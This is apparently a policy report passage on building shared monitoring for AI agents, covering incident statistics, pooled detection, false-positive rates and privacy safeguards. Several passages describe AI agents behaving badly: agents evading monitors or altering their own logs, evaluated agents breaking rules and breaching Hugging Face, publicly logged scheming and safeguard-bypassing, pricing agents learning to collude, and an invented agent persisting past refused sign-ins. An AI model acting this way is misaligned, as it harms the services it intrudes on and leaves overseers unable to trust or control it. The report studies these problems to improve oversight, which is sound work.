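In April 2026, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to apply disease-surveillance methods to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They started from the same problem the FDA had with dabigatran. A rise in reported incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. Their method corrects the monthly counts for reporting delays, divides them by a measure of use and adjusts for media interest. It then assigns each type of incident to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

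The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, with 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. This let the researchers check 75 incidents from the database against a nearly complete record.

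The database's monthly counts had almost no relation to the official ones, with a correlation of 0.12. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the two agreed in 15 per cent of months, against about 10 per cent by chance. Incidents entered the database 170 days late on average, but correcting for the delay did not remove the mismatch, so the likelier cause is that the news covers a small and unrepresentative share of collisions. Incidents per mile seemed to be falling while the raw count stayed flat, though the fall was not statistically significant.

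The second case was deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), for which nobody has official figures. Using 296 incidents, the method detected a lasting rise in risk in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts rose sharply. But the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a much weaker measure than miles driven. They also had no independent record to check the result against.

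Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should declare the phases, using the statistics as one input. Their results also support a more modest kind of pooling, in which an operator collects only the number of agent sessions from each provider, with no content. This would supply the missing measure of use. Anthropic's four incidents are much more informative to an outsider because the company disclosed how many transcripts it searched to find them.

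Counting sessions would not explain why an incident happened. In September 2026, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. The answer is long:

- everything the agent read, its written reasoning, and all changes to its memory;
- the tools it could use and the ones it actually used;
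- how much freedom its designers intended it to have, and how much it had in practice;
- who or what gave it each task, and whose identity and permissions it used;
- its messages to other agents.

This is expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested it on a large set of incidents. Companies could not reconstruct much of the list after an incident, so they would have to record it continuously. Pustozerova and colleagues separate what a company should keep from what it should disclose, and suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text and use broad categories that many incidents share. That would protect privacy, but it would also remove the narratives that make ASRS useful. NASA's analysts learn about unfamiliar hazards from pilots' own descriptions, and a form with fixed categories has no place for a kind of failure its designers did not foresee.

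The paper cites European aviation as evidence that people can be required to report and still be treated fairly when they do. A 2014 EU regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reports and requires identities to be removed. In 2025, experts advising California's governor proposed a similar system for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also wanted outsiders to check what companies disclose, partly because energy companies had known more about climate change than they shared with the public. Their advice supports independent scrutiny but leaves open whether an independent body should hold the records.

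### Agents that adapt and companies without licences

An agent, or the person directing it, might learn what a monitor looks for and avoid it. The aircraft whose data MITRE reads and the viruses that health departments track can't do this. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know the reporting scheme could keep their activity out of the reports, and that agents could alter their own logs. ASIAS shows all participants how it uses data, but an operator watching agents would have to keep some of its methods secret even from contributors, so contributors would have to trust it more.

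People in aviation also adapt, so the contrast is not absolute. A former FAA specialist told the NTSB that managers at the Washington control tower had often discouraged reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, because the reports made the tower look bad. Radar still recorded the aircraft. For agents, the cloud company's network records and the victim's logs could serve a similar purpose if the operator received them as well as the deployer's account.

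Aviation also has few companies to recruit. ASIAS could cover almost all airline flights with 41 members, each of which needed a licence to fly and already had recorders on board. The Army's absence shows how much one missing participant can matter. A monitoring operator for AI could cover a lot of agent activity by recruiting a few large laboratories, but it would miss agents run on downloaded models, and the companies that agents visit number in the millions.

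Speed may be the largest difference between monitoring aviation and monitoring AI agents. ASIAS helped introduce a safer approach path at Denver's airport in 2022, at the end of a ten-year effort to reduce the risk of collisions there. Slow analysis is still useful in aviation because an airport's location and terrain stay the same. AI companies replace their models within months, so a finding about last year's agents could be obsolete before a board had approved its release. An independent operator would therefore need a fast service for warnings, with authority to contact companies at once, and a separate, slower service for studies.

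The invented case of the wholesaler's agent shows why. An operator that copied ASIAS closely would receive records from provider A, cloud B and companies C and D, remove the identities and perhaps report some months later, too late for D, that agents were increasingly ignoring refused sign-ins. With a nightly federated query, the operator could ask every provider on Monday night to count sessions in which an agent kept trying after repeated refusals. A's machines would find the wholesaler's session while computing the answer, and A could pause the agent on Tuesday, a day before it entered D. The operator would see only a number. This would work only if the operator had thought to ask the question and A looked at the session behind the number.

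### Who pays, and who sits on the board

The government pays for all of the precedents, so they are less independent than they look. The FAA funds both ASRS and ASIAS, and MITRE gets most of its income from federal contracts. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the main public catalogue of software flaws would expire the next day, and CISA extended it at the last moment. A government that disliked an AI monitor's findings could close it by letting a contract lapse, without passing a law.

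Money from contributors carries the opposite risk. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. They point to minimum conditions that independent evaluators have proposed on access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal. METR's agreement with Anthropic brings in an outside organization, but Anthropic chose which one.

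A compulsory levy would be safer than either source. The FDA pays for part of Sentinel with fees from drug companies, which can't withhold the money if they dislike a finding. A levy on AI providers could work the same way if the law fixed the amount for several years. But this would require legislation, so the operator couldn't start quickly on a voluntary basis.

Even with secure funding, contributors could capture the operator through its board. Contributors to a voluntary pool can leave, so the operator has a reason to avoid questions that would embarrass the largest of them. At ASIAS, contributors also sit on the body that decides which analyses go ahead. AI laboratories might insist on the same arrangement, and the operator may have to accept it to get their data. It could still reserve board seats for representatives of customers and victims. It could also let accident investigators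 request an analysis without the board's consent, which the NTSB can't do at ASIAS.

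## Whether pooled records catch what separate monitors miss

People who favor an exchange, a government monitor or an independent operator all assume that combined records reveal harm that separate companies would miss. The assumption is sound in principle, and experiments with bank payments give it some support. But nobody seems to have published a test that pools sessions from several AI providers, and in most of the 2026 incidents a single company already had enough evidence to act.

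### Harm that no single holder can see

Most monitors judge each session separately, so they can miss harm that shows only across several sessions. Suppose a group spreads a campaign over 30 accounts at three providers. Each account's sessions may look ordinary, and only someone who could see all 30 accounts would notice that they have the same target. A provider can compare its own accounts with each other, but not with a competitor's.

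Agents can also do harm by arriving in large numbers. For example, a public register of medical suppliers that can answer 50,000 requests an hour might stop working when agents from ten providers each send it 8,000 requests in the same hour. Each provider would see only a modest amount of legitimate traffic. The register's staff would notice the failure at once without pooled records, but they may not know that agents caused it or whom to ask to slow down. Pooled records would help them find the cause.

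Price collusion is harder to notice, because nothing breaks and customers just pay more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which competing pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they didn't communicate. If sellers' agents did the same, each seller's log would show only an agent that had found a profitable price, while the pattern would appear in prices across the whole market.

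Regulators of wholesale electricity markets already search bids and prices for such patterns, which they can do without records from inside the bidders' software. Agent telemetry would be more useful after they find a pattern, to show which models the sellers used and what information the agents had. Even then, it might not settle whether the agents coordinated. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents with similar training may set similar prices without coordinating, and that in a new market nobody may know what competitive prices would look like.

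A similar problem arises when many companies rely on one model. Chan and colleagues point out that agents built from the same components could share the same weaknesses. Ten companies might each record one odd failure and treat it as bad luck. If all ten reported to the model's developer, it would be best placed to see the connection. But if customers download the model and run it themselves, the developer may never hear of the failures.

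### Tests of pooled detection

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that in simulated traffic a monitor that pooled evidence across accounts caught 65.8 per cent of campaigns, against 55 per cent for one that judged each transcript alone, at the same false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent. (The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags.)

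The test covered one provider's simulated traffic, so it does not show what pooling across providers would add. It could even support having each provider monitor its own agents, since a provider can compare its own accounts without sending records to anyone. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic did this after the fact, combining evidence from separate sessions to identify the spying campaign it reported in November 2025. The simulated traffic also contained only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. That ratio is probably far higher in a real provider's traffic, and the pooled monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

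The closest evidence on pooling across institutions comes from payments. Criminals spread their accounts over many banks, and each bank sees only its own customers, but the system that carries payments between banks has data from the whole network. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Bank of England tested how much this wider view helps detect financial crime. They used artificial data, which Finextra puts at 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions.

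According to BIS, the payment system working alone found 39 per cent of the illicit accounts, while banks and other payment companies found 44 per cent. When the banks could also use the payment system's findings, they caught 12 per cent more illicit accounts, which would raise their share from 44 per cent to about 49. The gain was larger for complicated schemes that involved many accounts at different banks, and for some of these the accuracy of detection doubled. Fintech News Switzerland reports a 26 per cent improvement on patterns of crime that were new to the system.

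If agents are like payments in this respect, a pool would be useful alongside providers' own monitors but a poor replacement for them. On its own, the central view did worse than the banks, presumably because a bank knows things about its customers that a payment record doesn't contain. A deployer likewise knows what its customer asked the agent to do.

Hertha also depended on training data and feedback that a pool of agent records would lack at first. BIS found that the software needed training on confirmed past cases, and that methods without it were far less effective. Banks have decades of confirmed fraud to learn from, while Anthropic's largest search produced only four incidents. Payment Expert (2025) adds that banks were more likely to act on an alert if they could see why the system had raised it, and that false positives increased without regular feedback. An operator would therefore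 need contributors to report back on each flag, so their work would continue after they handed over the records.

In a second experiment, Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, worked with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. The participants trained a model locally on each institution's data in turn, so no customer information had to move. Swift reports that it was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data. Swift was announcing its own project, and "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80. Still, the result suggests that institutions can get some of the benefit of pooling without a central store.

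Both experiments used invented transactions, and payments are much more uniform than agents' sessions. A fair test for agents would take real records from two or three providers and from some of the services their agents use, hide a set of known incidents among them, and compare the pool's results with the separate monitors' results. The test would need some of the same infrastructure as a pool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists infrastructure for sharing insights about how people use AI as a key challenge.

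### Signals that were seen but not acted on

The incidents of 2026 are the best real evidence available, and they mostly suggest that companies did not lack information. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases. It concluded that the companies had no reliable way to turn the evidence they held into a decision to stop a test or investigate further, and that missing telemetry was not the main problem.

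OpenAI's case, in which all the signals came from inside one company, fits this account best. On 27 June, a month after one of its teams had seen agents breaking the rules, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced the activity to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The outage came a week later, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days of the repairs.

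OpenAI also had a monitor that checked the written reasoning of many of its models in training, but it wasn't using the monitor in these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors knowing about the incident. But even a less reliable monitor would have given OpenAI another chance to stop the agents, without reducing any other company's privacy.

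An outside operator that received the same alert might have been less reluctant to interrupt the work, since it had no evaluation to finish. But it would have known less about the test and could not have stopped anything without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's own remedy is to expect staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A pool could adopt such a rule only if contributors gave the operator the power to order a pause.

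Raftari's comparison also gives some support to pooling. The people running the evaluations, the research infrastructure and corporate security each had different evidence, as did outside suppliers. Raftari recommends a shared record of the evidence and a named person with authority to pause related tests across teams. For OpenAI, this would have meant pooling records between its departments. It would have meant comparing records from several laboratories, as an exchange might have done, only for the faults in Irregular's test environments.

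Raftari worked from public documents, many of them written by the companies involved, and had little information about Google. It is also easier in hindsight to judge that signals should have led to action. Hugging Face's separate monitoring, by contrast, did catch the intrusion. The company correlated signals from its own systems, with AI helping to sort them from the daily noise. It needed outside records to learn whose agent was responsible, but not to detect and contain the intrusion.

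Incomplete records, like those behind Anthropic's missed January incident, would be a problem for any arrangement. When METR (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August only after METR pointed out gaps in those it had received. These investigators had OpenAI's cooperation and a single incident to study. The operator of a pool would receive records from many companies every day and would find gaps much harder to notice.

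### How many flags would be true

The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June may have had reason to expect a false alarm, because harmful sessions are so rare that nearly all flags are wrong, even from a good monitor.

Suppose a pool receives 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor flags 80 per cent of harmful sessions (its recall) and 1 per cent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It will therefore flag 80 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged session in 1,250 will be harmful.

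If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, the day's flags would take more than 8,000 hours to check, or a full day's work for over 1,000 reviewers. Automatically pausing every flagged session would avoid that work, but it would interrupt about 100,000 legitimate jobs a day to stop 80 harmful ones.

For half of its flags to be true, the monitor could raise only 80 false flags a day, a false-positive rate of 0.0008 per cent, or one in 125,000 harmless sessions.

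| False-positive rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 80 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 126 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 80 | 1 in 13 or 14 |
| 0.0008% | About 80 | 80 | 1 in 2 |

Better recall would barely help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions would be right in only about one of every 1,000 flags at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

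A monitor can also look better in tests than it performs in use because harm is rarer in use. The test by Brown and colleagues had 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one. At that ratio, the monitor in this example would raise 80 true flags for every 100 false ones, but the example has 100,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Harm may have been even rarer in Anthropic's search, with four incidents in 9.2 million flags, or one in 2.3 million.

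Adding more providers doesn't improve these odds by itself. If ten similar providers joined, the pool would have ten times as many true flags and ten times as many false ones. Companies that feared blame for a missed case might also set their monitors to flag more, just as banks over-report suspicious transactions, and that would lower the share of true flags.

A second piece of evidence about the same session could improve the odds. In the case of the wholesaler's agent, provider A has a slightly odd session and company C has a burst of refused sign-ins. Neither record means much alone, but together they are a good reason to call the wholesaler. Suppose half of the 80 harmful flagged sessions match a complaint or a refused sign-in at another company, but only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones does. The operator would be left with 40 true flags and about 100 false ones, which a small team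 could check in a day. It would also drop the 40 harmful sessions that had no match.

These rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example suggests that an operator would gain more from combining different kinds of records, such as a deployer's sessions and the logs of the services its agents visit, than from collecting the same kind of record from more deployers. Agent identifiers would make it much easier to match these records.

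A provider could also raise the share of flags that are true without a pool, by having a slower, more careful monitor check everything the first one flags. If the second monitor kept 90 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, it would leave 72 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. It would probably do worse, because a harmless session that looks suspicious to the first monitor is likely to look suspicious to the second. Another company's log is less likely to contain the same mistake.

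### Agents outside the pool

All these calculations leave out agents whose records never arrive. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines what people with no special access can learn about agents from public sources. The study drew on interviews with 14 experts and found that this depends on where the agent runs. The last column below is an inference from who holds the records.

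| How the agent runs | What an outsider can see | What a pool could receive |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs it in the cloud for its own use | Almost nothing, unless a mistake exposes a log or dashboard | Records from the company, the model provider and the cloud provider |
| A software vendor builds it into a product | The vendor's general security record and any published list of components | Records from the vendor, covering many customers |
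| It runs on a local machine but uses a provider's model over the internet | In principle, connections to the provider | The provider's model calls, but not everything the agent does locally |
| It runs entirely on the owner's machine | Traces "close to zero" | Nothing, unless the owner contributes |

Several of the experts thought that connections to model providers were the most promising thing for outsiders to watch, because only a few companies run the most capable models. But so many legitimate programs use these models that the volume of traffic is a poor sign of trouble. One security engineer said of years of attempts to flag odd behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that".

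People's accounts of what AI systems did are another public source. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that examined more than 183,000 transcripts shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or bypassing safeguards, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. Users decide what to post, so part of the rise may reflect growing interest in the subject. The project shows that outsiders can collect useful evidence without a provider's permission, but Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

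Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create the largest gap in coverage. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of the law on abusive sexual images, describes the same gap in that field. The provider of a closed model can monitor people as they use it, but investigators of open-weight models have to rely on indirect signs, many of which are easy to falsify.

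How much this matters depends on how capable the downloaded models are. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called the reasoning of models on cheap consumer hardware "extremely limited". Organisations with better machines can do much more. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse its own break-in after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models involved in the incident. A pool that covered most dangerous agents today could therefore cover a much smaller share within a year or two.

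Cloud companies could fill part of the gap, since many people who run their own agents rent machines from them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers an automated system that would keep a customer's logs only when it found strong signs of misuse. A cloud company might also look for unusual patterns of computing, but misuse may not require enough extra computing to stand out. It could check customers' identities too, but critics consider such checks incompatible with privacy rules.

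Companies may not know about all the agents on their own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways of finding agents that employees had installed without approval. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless program that behaved like an agent. The paper's own detector also checked which service a program was contacting, and it flagged none of the harmless programs. It found every test agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that worked only intermittently in about one scan in three. A model that runs locally creates no outside traffic to detect. The test used only 12 artificial agents on one computer, so the exact rates mean little, but it shows that an honest contributor could leave agents out of its reports without realising it.

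Even the largest laboratories could keep some agents out of a compulsory pool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and that the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one OpenAI had never released. A law that defined coverage the same way would miss the agents responsible for most of the summer's best-known incident.

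People who intend harm also have the most reason to stay out of a pool, so the agents inside it would be better behaved on average than those outside. An operator could reduce this problem by recruiting the organisations that agents visit. A hotel site or freight firm has a record of the agents that visit it, wherever their models run. Bollinger and colleagues note that a report from someone who dealt with a locally run agent may be the only outside record that anything happened. But such a report depends on a person noticing the agent, and some of the year's victims did not.

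## How much the operator may collect, and who may see it

An operator could close some gaps in a pool's coverage by collecting more data, including the logs of the hotels, shops and freight firms that agents visit. Each addition would improve its chance of catching a harmful agent, but would also reveal more about the users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. How intrusive this would be depends on both how much the operator holds and who can open the records.

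### What an agent's records reveal

Suppose someone uses an agent to renew a prescription, dispute a rent increase and look for a new job. The pharmacy, the landlord and the recruiter each learn about one of these tasks, but the agent's log covers all three, along with the user's reasons. The log may also contain the agent's guesses about things the user never said. For example, an agent that sees several clinic appointments in a calendar may write in its reasoning that the user is probably ill.

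Chan and colleagues warn that if agents replace people in many activities, information about the agents may be "tantamount to information about the users". They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because a few deployers handle so much of what agents do. A government that wanted to follow a person's dealings with a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruiter would once have had to approach all three, but if the person used an agent for these dealings, it might need to approach only the agent's deployer.

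Businesses have similar worries. A wholesaler's price comparisons show what it plans to buy, and a law firm's agent may read its clients' secrets. The log also includes people who never chose to use an agent, such as anyone who has e-mailed the user, and the user can't accept a provider's terms on their behalf.

Chan and colleagues conclude that companies and governments should collect data in proportion to the risk of an agent's work. They suggest, for example, that an agent trading shares might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader. This is a sensible starting point, but the risk isn't always obvious beforehand. An agent that compares suppliers' prices would probably count as low-risk, yet in the invented case of the wholesaler, it broke into a freight firm's systems.

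### Detail and quantity

Chan and colleagues classify access to records by detail and quantity. Aggregated information consists of totals and averages, de-identified records describe single sessions without identifying the user, and identifiable records include the user's identity. Someone might have access to all the records, to the results of approved searches, or to single records they request with a compelling reason.

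The level of detail and the number of records can vary separately. A researcher might see totals calculated from every record, while a detective sees one record in full. Chan and colleagues argue that each party should get only as much detail and as many records as its legitimate purpose requires. For access to identifiable records about particular users, they suggest requiring the party to show a compelling need, get approval from an outside adjudicator, or both.

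The table applies this scheme to an operator that receives a continuous stream. The approvals and time limits are suggestions, since no such operator exists yet.

| Who | Detail | Quantity | For how long | On whose approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Identifiable for their own customers; for others, only the facts needed to act on a warning | Their own records, and single warnings | Until they have dealt with the warning | None for their own records; the operator's duty analyst for warnings |
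| The operator's analysts | De-identified | Approved searches, and sessions that the automatic monitor flags | 30 days; one year for flagged sessions | A supervisor for each new kind of search; an outside adjudicator to learn a name |
| Regulators | Aggregated; identifiable when investigating a particular company | Regular statistics, and single records on request | Until the investigation and any appeal end | An outside adjudicator for identifiable records |
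| Police | Identifiable | Single records about a named suspect or event | As long as criminal procedure requires | A judge |
| Researchers | Aggregated or de-identified | Approved searches, run on the operator's machines | The length of the project, with no copies taken away | An independent review panel |
| The public | Aggregated | Published statistics | Permanently | The operator, under published rules |

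In the wholesaler's case, the operator's monitor might flag the session on Monday night, after company C's systems had refused the agent several times. An analyst would read the session with the wholesaler's name removed and send a warning to provider A, which already knows who its customer is. C would learn that an agent from A had tried to get in. Neither the operator's staff nor A's competitors would need to know the wholesaler's name.

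The scheme has exceptions. Chan and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, collects identifiable information about traders above a certain volume to combine their accounts at different brokers. An operator looking for one person behind 30 accounts would also need to link them, and de-identified records would help only if all 30 carried the same code.

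Financial firms already use some of these controls. FATF's *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022), a set of case studies from the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes a Dutch fraud register that dates from 1997. An authorised officer at a bank or insurer enters a person's details and learns only whether there is a match. To find out more, the officer must ask the firm that made the entry, and staff at both firms must check that the match is real. The firm that searched can't refuse a customer because of the match alone. People listed in the register can ask to see their entry, have it corrected and appeal to an outside body.

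The planners of COSMIC, Singapore's platform for banks, wanted a log of every time someone views, edits or downloads sensitive data. An operator of shared monitoring for AI agents would need the same kind of log. Without it, nobody could tell whether an analyst had looked up a neighbour or a competitor's staff had searched for a customer list.

### What removing names achieves

The table relies heavily on de-identified records, but removing names often doesn't conceal people's identities. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each name replaced by a number. Within days, *New York Times* reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. An agent's session usually contains far more than a list of searches.

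AI has also made it easier to identify people this way. In January 2026 the researcher Tianshi Li examined interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without their names. Li used widely available models with web search to link 6 of the 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist. An operator could have a model delete identifying details before an analyst reads a session, but the analyst often needs those details.

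Bank records are easier to disguise, because a code can replace an account number without changing the rest of the payment. The TriBank pilot in Britain analysed a year of disguised payments by small and medium-sized businesses at three banks. According to FATF, the software found large, complex clusters of linked payments without knowing whose accounts they were. But when the banks looked up the customers, they found an ordinary explanation for a number of them. FATF took this as a sign that disguised transactions alone are unlikely to be enough to detect money laundering.

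A system in Mexico shares still less. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) explains that each bank turns the details of a suspicious customer into a hash, a string of characters that is always the same for the same input but can't be reversed directly. A central machine passes the hashes between banks without reading or keeping any data. If another bank has the same customer, it gets an alert. Companies could use such a system to compare the network addresses of agents that had caused them trouble. They would need a secret key, though, because there are only about 4.3 billion older-style addresses, and without a key anyone could hash them all and look for matches. The system also finds only what somebody has already flagged.

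### Publishing counts without exposing anyone

When publishing statistics for the public, the operator could use differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. The method adds random noise to a statistic to hide whether any particular person is in the data. Formally, if two sets of records differ by only one user, the probability of publishing any given result from one set can be at most *e*^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

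Suppose the operator wants to publish how many users had agents that ignored a refused sign-in last month. Each user adds at most one to the count, however many sessions they ran, and the operator chooses ε = 0.5. Any published figure is then at most *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a given user in the data as without. The usual method adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8, and the published figure is within 6 of the true count 95 per cent of the time.

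If the true count is 400, the published figure will therefore almost always be between 394 and 406, which is accurate enough to show a trend. But if the true count is 3, the figure could easily be 0 or 7. If no agent had ignored a refusal, the noise alone would still produce a figure of 3 or more about one time in nine.

So the operator can use this method to publish trends safely, but not to find a rare attacker. Better engineering couldn't change that, because the method is designed to hide the presence of any one user, including an attacker. A campaign spread over 30 accounts might noticeably raise the relevant count, but the count wouldn't reveal which accounts were responsible.

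The protection also weakens with each new statistic the operator publishes. If the operator published the same count every day for 30 days, and the same user could appear in all of them, the simplest accounting would add the parameters to get a total of 15, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 0.5, the operator would have to raise the standard deviation of each day's noise to about 85, which would make a count of 400 rather unreliable.

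Hiding a company's presence can take much more noise than hiding a single user's. A firm with 300 employees who use agents could add 300 to the count. Hiding that firm would take noise with a standard deviation of about 850, which would make the figure of 400 useless. An operator with many business customers would have to choose between publishing much cruder statistics and accepting that a large customer's activity might be detectable.

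### Clio and what followed

AI companies have already built tools that study their users in aggregate. An early example is Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and description. The system drops groups with too few users, and a further check removes descriptions that still reveal private details. Analysts see a map of topics without having to read the conversations.

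Tamkin and colleagues used Clio on a million conversations to find out what people used Claude for. Clio also had some success in detecting misuse, finding a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the similarity between accounts revealed the network, and Anthropic removed it. To remove it, Anthropic had to link the group to particular accounts, so the enforcement team needed more access than the researchers who study general trends. Clio also leaves out groups below a minimum size, so it could miss a small campaign.

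Companies later used similar methods to study use on a larger scale. Anthropic has published reports on AI and work since February 2025, and in September 2025 OpenAI and outside economists used automatic classifiers to study more than a million ChatGPT conversations, so that no researcher had to read users' messages. Clio relies on several filters that seem to work in tests, but it offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In June 2025, Daogao Liu and other Google researchers presented Urania, which produces comparable summaries and uses differential privacy to provide such a guarantee.

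Anthropic extended the approach to agents in February 2026, when it studied millions of interactions through its coding tool and the service it sells to other developers. For the developers' agents, it analysed single tool calls instead of whole jobs, because it couldn't see how the developers had built them. An operator would need records from those developers, or agent identifiers, to analyse whole jobs.

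These tools are good evidence that a company can learn a lot about its users without staff reading their conversations. They are weaker evidence that a shared operator could do the same, because in each case the company that ran the analysis already held the data. A provider could run such a tool itself and send the operator only the summaries, just as it would answer a federated query.

### The Dutch banks' joint monitor

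Five Dutch banks went further and built a working pool, and the dispute about it is the best available guide to how European authorities might treat a pool for monitoring agents. In September 2019, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and Volksbank said they would explore monitoring payments jointly, according to ABN AMRO's *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering* (2019). They founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in July 2020.

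TMNL began with business customers only. FATF describes how it worked:

- Each bank replaced names, account numbers and other identifying details with codes. The banks used common secret keys, which a third party kept.
- The same account got the same code at every bank, so TMNL could follow money from one bank to another without knowing whose it was.
- When its software found an unusual pattern, TMNL sent an alert to each bank involved, with a code that only that bank could match to a customer.
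- The bank's own investigators reviewed the alert and decided whether to report the customer to the authorities.

TMNL's early results were promising. Its first models found many patterns that crossed banks, and the banks reported some of them. GCFFC's *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime* credits TMNL with cutting the time spent on financial intelligence tasks by 85 per cent. That figure measures efficiency, not how much money laundering the banks stopped.

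The banks wanted to include private customers and hand over more of their monitoring to TMNL, which required a new law. The Dutch data protection authority objected from the start that the measures were out of proportion to their purpose. In March 2020, it advised the government not to proceed with the draft law without dealing with this objection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, was also unusually critical of the missing safeguards, and the government added 18 subparagraphs on personal data.

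The changes did not satisfy Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which called the plan mass surveillance through a banking dragnet at a parliamentary round table in January 2023. It argued that only a small share of payments is connected to money laundering, so the banks would in effect be searching everyone. It also warned that people wrongly marked as high-risk might be unable to get an account anywhere, and that their only remedy would be an expensive court case. Replacing names with codes didn't answer these objections, because the banks could still identify the customer behind an alert.

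The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in May 2024, then settled the matter by allowing joint monitoring with restrictions. A comparison in the Dutch parliamentary papers, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, sets out the differences.

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Any firms in the EU with duties against money laundering, even in different sectors |
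| Whose records | All customers', except private individuals' payments under €100 | Customers linked to higher risk, or about whom firms need more information to decide |
| Which records | Transactions | Transactions, customer information, ownership and suspicious transactions |
| Check before it starts | No formal one | Supervisors, where appropriate with the data protection authority, verify the safeguards and the impact assessment |
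| Use of results | No automatic decisions | No use of AI or algorithms without human intervention |

The regulation thus lets firms share more about fewer people. This removed TMNL's main advantage, its ability to find suspicious patterns among customers whom no bank had suspected. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported in July 2024 that the banks were closing TMNL because they considered its model incompatible with the new rules. The government also dropped joint monitoring from its bill, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*. The EU rules should apply from mid-2027.

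NL Times reports that the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, wanted to reopen discussion of joint monitoring, saying that the country could not be strict on criminals, protect privacy and reduce the burden of rules all at once. In January 2025, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that he would consult the privacy authority before going further. In Germany, Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and the savings banks announced a joint venture against financial crime in November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Finanzbranche rückt im Kampf gegen Geldwäsche zusammen* (2026), so large banks evidently still see a use for working together.

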